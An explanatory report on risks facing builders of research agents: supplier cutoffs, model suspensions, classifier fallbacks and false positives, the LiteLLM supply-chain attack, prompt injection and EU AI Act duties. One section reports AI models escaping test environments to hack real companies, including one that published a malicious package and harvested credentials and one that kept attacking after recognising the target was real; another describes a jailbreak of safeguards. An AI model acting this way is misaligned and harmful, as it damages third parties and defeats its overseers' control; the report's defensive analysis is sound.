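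Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models until then but would receive no future ones, including Astra, a much stronger model that OpenAI was about to release.

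OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. According to Benzinga, the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI added that it became more accountable for how customers used its models as the models became more capable.

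The sworn admission is good evidence that the concern was real. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken a competitor to Codex, and Musk had sued the company and lost in May. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced its decision.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). He had an obvious interest in playing down the loss. The figure is also an average across all customers, and a team that used only OpenAI's models would have had to replace all of them.

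OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

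OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams but didn't explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, such as OpenAI wanting more revenue before it goes public. Customers spent more than two months preparing for a cutoff that didn't come, and Cursor's own supply did not include Astra until December.

### What a customer's own key would restore

Customers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI at standard prices and entering their own API key, the code OpenAI uses to identify and bill a customer. However, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, points out that a personal key doesn't restore several convenient features that depend on access through Cursor itself, including automatic model choice, background agents, the command line and the programming interface.

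Someone who types questions into the editor could switch to a personal key and notice little difference. A laboratory that starts fifty analyses from a script every night would have a bigger problem, because scripts use the command line or the programming interface. Research agents usually run from scripts too. Sakana's pipeline, for example, launches coding agents as workers without anyone typing into an editor.

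A builder who relies on a product like Cursor therefore depends on two contracts, its own with the product's maker and the maker's with the model supplier. The builder can't negotiate the second contract and may not know that it contains a change-of-control clause. Buying directly from the supplier removes that dependency, but the supplier can still refuse service. The builder can prepare by running one complete task with its own key while the normal route still works, to see which features fail.

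### Moving an agent to another supplier

If the supplier refuses to sell to the builder at all, the agent needs a different model. The prompts and skills are plain text and easy to copy, but the builder probably tuned them to the old model's behavior. Suppose the old model tended to stop too early, and the builder added an instruction to keep checking the result. A more persistent model might follow the same instruction until it has used up the whole budget.

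Tool calls need translation as well. OpenAI's interface delivers a tool's arguments as a string the harness must parse, while Anthropic's delivers them as a structured object. Suppliers also label events such as refusals differently. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), hides some of these differences. When Claude's safety system declines a request, Anthropic's interface gives the reason as "refusal", which Inspect reports under its general label, "content_filter". Such a translation layer lets one harness work with several suppliers, but it can't help much if the new model often writes malformed requests, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues.

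The reasoning from an unfinished run is the hardest part to move to another supplier's model. That model can't read the parts of a Codex run that OpenAI encrypts, so it would receive the commands and results but not the full reasons for them. The builder can limit this loss by saving the agent's plans and findings in ordinary files. OpenScientist does this at the end of each round, so another model could continue from the last completed round.

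### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On 12 June, a US government export control order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers from both models.

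Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers who rented the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

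Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, though the company had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The government had to act before these tests were finished. Waiting could have been dangerous if the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people.

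Anthropic's other models stayed available, so builders could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Few agents can have depended on Fable 5 three days after its launch, but a similar order a year after launch would do far more damage. Builders would also have no notice period in which to compare the old model with its replacement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. In a university laboratory with members from several countries, such controls could bar some members from running the agent.

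### When a different model answers

Since Fable 5 returned, most restrictions have affected individual requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. If a classifier blocks a request, what happens next depends on how the customer accessed the model.

| Route | What happens after a block | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
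| Claude's apps, default setting | The app runs the request again on an Opus model | A notice and the other model's answer |
| Programming interface, no fallback set | Nothing further | A refusal that names the type of safeguard |
| Programming interface, fallback set | Anthropic's server tries a model that the builder named or that Anthropic recommends | That model's answer, or a refusal if it also declines or is unavailable |

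In the apps, Anthropic sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. Composed agents normally use the programming interface, where the builder's own software can retry with another model or Anthropic's server can do so automatically. For an automatic retry, the builder can name a fallback model in the request, as an example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* also describes a default mode that uses the company's recommended models. At launch, the feature supported only fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

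A refusal can easily go unnoticed inside an agent. Anthropic returns it with HTTP code 200, the standard signal that a request succeeded, and the answer can be empty. A harness that checks only for error codes would pass the empty answer on. If a subagent refused to search for a gene's links to disease, the main agent might conclude that there are none. The harness also has to read the stop reason, and the trace should record which model completed each step.

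Fallbacks also complicate evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Some evaluators accepted the fallback answers, while others counted refusals as failures. If, for example, Fable 5 would have solved 70% of the blocked tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 50%, accepting the fallback answers would lower the total score by 1.6 points (0.08 × 20), and counting refusals as failures would lower it by 5.6 points (0.08 × 70).

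Anthropic briefly planned to restrict help with developing advanced language models without telling the customer. Willison (2026) quotes its launch announcement, which said that the safeguards against such work would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would give weaker help, without refusing or falling back. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, altering the model's internal signals as it ran, and adding a small set of extra weights. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the hidden treatment ended on 11 June, when Anthropic added a reason code to its responses. Anthropic's support pages now list such work among the requests that may fall back, which is consistent with that report.

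Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. Large developers probably send more than that, which would lower the percentage. A group building agents for machine-learning research is more likely than most to be affected, and a tester who didn't know about the safeguards would have blamed the agent for the weaker results.

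### Safeguards and legitimate research

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic argues that models of this class could substantially help people planning cyberattacks or biological harm. It therefore deliberately sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards is then likely to get only the harmless requests in the margin answered. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

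When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A supplier may still consider this worthwhile if a single harmful answer could contribute to an epidemic, but most of the burden falls on the researchers whose requests the classifier blocks.

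Agents are more exposed to these errors than people who type single questions, because Anthropic's checks cover files, search results, memory and material from connectors as well as the user's message. An agent reviewing the literature on a virus could trigger a block by opening a paper, even if the original question was harmless. The paper then stays in the prompt and might trigger further blocks until the harness removes it.

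There are few good measurements of how often this happens to researchers. The 8% from Artificial Analysis covers general tasks before the launch, so it isn't a rate for biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic measured this itself, and the improvement it describes is mainly in everyday health and educational questions, so a virologist might see a much smaller change.

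An 85% reduction is also hard to interpret without the original rate. If 5% of an agent's steps had triggered a fallback before the update, a 20-step analysis would have had a 64% chance of at least one fallback (1 − 0.95²⁰). After an 85% cut, the rate per step would be 0.75% and the chance about 14%. These figures assume independent steps, so they would be wrong for an agent that keeps sending the same flagged file.

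Anthropic tightened and then loosened its safeguards for computer security. The classifier it trained to end the suspension blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became.

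Researchers may also have to pay for a mistaken block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for some requests that it stops before any output, including those its biology classifier stops. It does this to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and limits the charge to classifiers with the fewest false positives. It doesn't charge when other classifiers, such as the one for cybersecurity, stop a request before any output.

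### Trusted access

Some suppliers try to reduce these errors by checking who the customer is. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a few organisations access to Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that make Fable 5 decline requests. For biology, Anthropic developed an access programme with the US government and announced it alongside Fable 5.1.

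This approach is sensible because a supplier often can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack. But the approach favours organisations that a supplier or government already trusts. On 26 June, for instance, the US government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

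Access checks are harder to apply to composed agents, because the organisation that passes the check may not be the one asking the questions. If OpenScientist's builders had special access and offered the agent as a service, Anthropic would have to rely on them to check every user. If each hospital ran its own copy, each would need its own approval. Other scientists without access to the model might then be unable to repeat a published run, even with the same code and data.

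Safety monitoring can also conflict with rules on private data. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that can't allow outside storage of patient records would have to choose another model or remove the sensitive data first. Anthropic offers eligible customers Fable 5.1 without data retention while it prepares a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

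### Terms that forbid competing models

OpenAI's complaint about xAI rests on a common contract term that forbids customers from using a model's output to develop a competing model. OpenAI notes that xAI's own terms are similar. Anthropic's terms also prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and *Claude API* (2026), Spokes Wiki's summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists "frontier_llm" as the refusal category for such work.

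Suppliers have a reasonable case for these terms, because distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's ability for much less than the model cost to train. Anthropic adds that safeguards are needed as well as contracts, since otherwise the companies most willing to break the terms would gain the most. But the terms also protect established suppliers from competition, and Anthropic now sells its own research product, Claude Science, alongside the models it rents to other builders.

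Most builders who use an agent to analyse proteins or design a battery won't produce a competing language model. Machine-learning research is a less clear case. For example, Sakana's agents, which ran on commercial models, improved a procedure for training an open-weight language model on mathematics. Whether a supplier would consider such a project competition may depend on the size and purpose of the resulting model.

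The same terms can make it harder to leave a supplier. A builder who wants an open-weight fallback could train it on successful traces from the current agent, so that it learns the same tools and procedures. If those traces contain Claude's or GPT's output, this is a form of distillation, and the supplier might treat the result as a competing model. Before training, the builder should get a written answer from the supplier on whether this is allowed. The builder should also label every trace with the model that produced it, so that any traces it has no right to use can be removed later.

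## Failures in shared software and outsourced test environments

A builder can prepare for the loss of a supplier by sending model calls through an open-source Python library such as LiteLLM, which works with many suppliers. But the builder's program then needs a key for each supplier it can call, and in March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole keys and other secrets.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

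Programmers usually install Python libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 there on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and added version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the environment variables in which programs often keep API keys. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the code, while version 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server.

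The attackers probably got in through another shared component, a security scanner called Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system did not restrict Trivy to a specific version and ran it in the same environment that held the passwords for publishing new releases. A compromised copy of the scanner could read those passwords, which let the attackers upload directly to PyPI.

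Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,020 and 780 a minute, so the accounts differ mainly in the length of the window. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI runs the registry. Neither download count equals the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

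FutureSearch, which sells a product that does research for its users, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes how a plugin running inside Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch says none of its users' data leaked.

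The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but nobody has confirmed the amount or how the group obtained the data.

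A research agent could lose data in the same way. According to Edison Scientific, PaperQA2, an agent that searches scientific papers, supports LiteLLM's models by default, though there is no evidence that the attack affected it. Suppose a laboratory runs a similar agent on a server that also holds a cloud key for its patient records. A routine update installs the compromised version, which sends the key to the attackers, and they use it to download the records from their own computer. Removing the package doesn't stop them, because the key works until the laboratory replaces it. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises treating every credential on an affected machine as exposed.

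Calling a supplier directly doesn't remove the risk. LiteLLM (2026) reports that in May attackers published a malicious version of the French AI company Mistral's own Python package.

### Simulated targets and real companies

Builders may also hire another firm to provide an agent's test environment. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks where AI companies measure how well their models can hack. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. During 2026, models from four companies left these simulations and broke into real organisations' systems.

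Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model had to help a dishonest employee reach confidential data at an invented company. Irregular had failed to notice that the company's name matched a real domain, and the environment had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real company.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the discovery of the problem to 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, found six that had reached real systems, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026).

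In a statement on 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability in another company's systems, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Willison (2026) quotes the statement in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

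Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target and entered two other companies' systems with credentials it found in public repositories. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected AI companies in late July.

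| Company | How it learned of the breach | Public disclosure | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular; treats the fixes as its own responsibility |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment; will review its own approach to outside tests |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August | Irregular's misconfiguration |
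| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September | Saw no need to disclose; worked with Irregular on changes to its testing |

Irregular accepted that its oversight caused the name clash and that it had unintentionally left internet access on. But it traced the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. In one of the other two, which a name clash can't explain, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's scanner, from which Claude obtained credentials. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also criticised Irregular for not giving a total number of incidents. The Record counted three affected AI companies, and Google later became the fourth.

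Google argued that it didn't need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped in each case. Stopping probably limited the damage, but Gemini had already entered the systems. Models also can't be relied on to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real.

### What carries over to research agents

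These models were prompted to attack a target, not to do research, and the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents can't show how often an ordinary research agent would break into anything. But the weakness in the set-up applies to research agents too. Anthropic's prompt said that there was no internet access, but saying so didn't block the connection. It also made matters worse, because Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the simulation.

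A research agent could make a similar mistake about its surroundings. If its prompt describes a database as a test copy but the connector leads to the original, the agent might delete real records while trying out a cleaning script. Codex's sandbox wouldn't prevent this if the connector is an MCP tool, because the sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools.

Such failures can also be hard to find by sampling. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have only a 4% chance of seeing one. If the test environment should have no network traffic, automatic traffic monitoring is more practical than sampling. Where a test needs internet access, unusual traffic can still be a warning sign. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team discovered unsanctioned agent activity in such a test through unusual data transfers.

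### Misleading text in papers, web pages and tools

Research agents spend much of their time reading material that strangers wrote. The model receives this material in the same prompt as its instructions and can't always distinguish the two, so it may follow text in a paper or web page as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) describes three such flaws in Gemini products, which could have exposed users' locations and saved information. Google has since fixed them.

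Even without leaking data, a compromised literature agent could leave out a contrary result or rate a weak study too highly, and its report would look normal. This differs from an ordinary tool error because an attacker can choose which conclusion to distort.

Tool descriptions and skills deserve at least as much suspicion as papers, because their purpose is to tell the model what to do. A third party may change a description after the builder has checked it. When agents share memory, one agent's summary of a misleading page can influence the others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, warns that personal agents connected through email and shared documents would have the ingredients for a computer worm.

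Filters can catch some misleading text, but a builder should assume that some will get through and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

### Which remedies would have helped

Pinning packages to exact versions would have been builders' most direct protection against the LiteLLM attack. A lock file records each package's exact version and a checksum that detects any change to it. A builder who installed from a lock file made before the attack would not have received the compromised versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because it used pinned packages. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed the compromised versions. A lock file protects only the builder's own installations. If the builder publishes an agent as a package, its users may still get the newest LiteLLM.

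PyPI also recommends a cooldown, for example a rule against installing anything less than three days old. That would have kept out the LiteLLM versions and the package that Claude published. Cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes, so builders need a way to make exceptions. A cooldown also works only if someone finds the malware during the wait, and in LiteLLM's case a bug helped expose it.

Signatures and other proofs of origin let users check that a release came through the normal process. The malicious versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public code, so an installer that required such proof could have rejected them. FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived ones tied to a specific build process, would have prevented the attack. That claim is probably too strong, because the compromised scanner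 was already running inside LiteLLM's build system and might have been able to misuse the release process itself.

Least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs, deals with that problem. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code but not its publishing passwords, and LiteLLM now plans to run scans and releases in separate environments. A builder can apply the same rule to a research agent by giving it read-only access to one dataset and a model key with a spending limit. Malware could still steal those credentials, but it could do much less with them. Irregular's models, by contrast, used credentials and weaknesses they found outside the test, so restricting the agent's own credentials would have done little to stop them.

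After a failure, a component inventory helps builders find out quickly whether they used LiteLLM and which keys to replace, although it would not have stopped either failure. The inventory has to include the dependencies of plugins and coding agents, since FutureSearch received the bad version through a plugin. It should also record which outside firm runs each test environment, so that a warning about one scenario reaches everyone who uses it.

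Network limits would have helped in both cases. If an agent's server can reach only a short list of approved addresses, malware can't send stolen keys to an unfamiliar one, and a model can't attack a company outside the test. Someone has to check that the limits work, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed the connection was closed. Before each run, a small program could try to reach an unapproved address and cancel the run if it gets through. The limits should also restrict what an agent can send to approved addresses, because many research agents need PyPI for downloads, but Claude used it to upload malware.

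Irregular argues that hacking tests are less realistic without internet access, but it has cut off that access until it has a new way to contain the models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A research agent that can't search the open web may likewise miss relevant work. One compromise is to let one agent search the web without access to private data, and another analyse the data without access to the web. The second agent should still treat the first one's notes as untrusted.

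Incident-reporting clauses in contracts help only after someone notices a breach. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until late July. After Anthropic raised the alarm, Irregular notified OpenAI within two days. A reporting deadline would have changed little without a duty to monitor the tests. OpenAI plans to set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices in outside tests. Contracts should also specify who must warn outside victims, whatever the law on liability. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems.

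## Legal duties across model makers and agent builders

Contracts can divide much of the work of testing and warning, but legislation also sets some duties. Halvern Bio, a company invented for illustration, has 30 employees in Boston and $6 million in annual revenue. It sells drug companies and hospitals in the European Union and the United States an agent that analyses gene and protein data. The agent is built on a closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Halvern paid the supplier to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on 20 million tokens of Halvern's own examples, then added database connectors, some open-source skills and a specialised model that ranks possible drug targets.

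### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a model that can do many different tasks and supplies it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system sells or launches a system under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. In this case, the model's supplier is the model provider, Halvern is the system provider, and the customers are deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the definition of a provider applies wherever the company is established, so Halvern counts as a provider even though it is based in Boston.

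Real supply chains don't fit these roles neatly, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses four groups instead: model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Halvern is both a fine-tuner and an integrator. The people who wrote its skills and run its databases have no obvious place in either scheme.

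Agents are not a separate legal category. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it has an interface, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk through a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement (Annex III), or through products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I). Analysing protein data for a drug company is not on the Annex III list. Halvern still has to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. The rules on synthetic content include text, so it also has to make sure that software can recognise the agent's reports as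 AI-generated. A customer that publishes such a report on a matter of public interest without human review has to disclose that AI generated it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* gives the dates for the transparency rules.

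| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses |
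| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### What the supplier owes Halvern

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents. The table compares that minimum with what Halvern would want to know.

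| Information | In the required minimum? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes |
| Maximum length of input and output | Yes |
| Relevant software versions | Yes, where applicable |
| Type and origin of training and test data | Yes, where applicable |
| Test results and the harness used to obtain them | No |
| Computing used for training | No |
| Planned changes or retirement date | No |

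The supplier must record its evaluation results, but in a separate file that it gives to the authorities on request. Halvern could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without seeing how it performed. The supplier could reply that the same article protects trade secrets. The wording supports both arguments, so Halvern would do better to ask for the results before it signs a contract.

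Open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations do. A builder that switches to a smaller open-weight model to avoid depending on a supplier may therefore lose the right to documentation, though it can test the model freely.

Some closed models also have more time to comply. The Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model, so dated snapshots that researchers need to tell apart may count as one model in law. If the original model reached the market before August 2025, the provider could release a version in 2026 under a new name and still have until August 2027 to comply.

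### When a fine-tune creates a new model provider

Halvern changed the model's parameters, so it needs to know whether it has become a model provider itself. The legal question is whether the change significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns this into a number. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model:

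- threshold = original training compute / 3

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, Halvern's fine-tune took about:

- 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is roughly 280,000 times below the threshold. But Halvern probably doesn't know the original figure, since suppliers rarely publish it and Annex XII doesn't require it. If a modifier can't know or estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Halvern would be about 28,000 times below the systemic-risk figure. To cross it, Halvern would have to train the model on more than 550 billion tokens.

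Computing used to generate private synthetic training data counts too. Suppose Halvern's agent generated the 20 million tokens and Halvern discarded nine drafts for every one it kept. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the full 200 million tokens would add 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The total would still be less than 1/6,000 of the lower threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their obligations are then limited to the modification. This is sensible for Halvern, which can't document a training run it had no part in. But training compute is a poor measure of danger. A short fine-tune could weaken a model's refusals, and connecting a laboratory robot uses no training compute at all. The Commission describes the one-third test as indicative and expects that it may change,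 so a modification that uses little compute but has a drastic effect could still raise the question of whether the modifier has become a provider.

### How far the research exemption reaches

An agent for scientists may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exclusion covers research and testing on a system before it is sold or put into service.

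A university group that builds an agent for its own experiments has a good case for exclusion under Article 2(6). The exclusion wouldn't cover the commercial model the agent uses, which the supplier developed for many purposes, so the supplier would still have its duties.

Halvern's position is less clear. Its agent does nothing but research, and Article 2(6) doesn't mention whether the developer charges for it. But under Recital 25 of the Act (recitals explain a law's purpose), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system that people use for research stays within the rules. Halvern could read the exclusion as covering any specialised research tool, while a regulator could read it as protecting scientific projects rather than commercial products. Halvern's marketing would matter a great deal, because research is no longer the agent's sole purpose if the website also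 offers it for choosing patients' treatment.

The testing exclusion is easier to apply, but it ends sooner. It covers Halvern while it develops a new version in its own offices, but Halvern has to comply once it offers that version to customers. Since the duties for a research agent that isn't high-risk are light, Halvern may find it cheaper to meet them than to rely on an exemption that a court might interpret narrowly.

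### When a customer turns research into treatment

Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys the agent for research, then uses it to decide which cancer patients should receive a drug. The agent's intended purpose has changed, and it may now be a medical device. It would be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is either a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law also requires an outside body to assess it. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside this category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, but software that guides cancer treatment would normally need outside assessment.

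Article 25 settles who then becomes responsible. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company or hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

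The third case applies to the hospital. Halvern would stop being the provider of that system but would have to help the hospital comply. Under the 2026 amendments, it would have to provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Halvern can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The supplier of Halvern's coding agent can use the same kind of statement to avoid having to help Halvern.

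A different paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with an AI system, model, tool or service to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendments added AI models to that list, which closes a gap for composed agents. This paragraph has no opt-out like the one above, but it doesn't oblige a supplier to accept a customer, so a supplier unwilling to help could forbid medical use in its terms. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so Halvern would have to check its borrowed skills without any help from their authors.

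None of this help is a legal right until the high-risk rules start, which for medical devices is in August 2028. Systems already on the market by then can stay under the old rules as long as their design doesn't change significantly. An agent may not keep this exemption for long. If the supplier retires the base model and Halvern has to install another, a regulator might well consider this a significant change, and all the high-risk duties would then apply at once.

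Halvern also can't count on avoiding the high-risk classification by splitting a medical decision among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, extend to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Such guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

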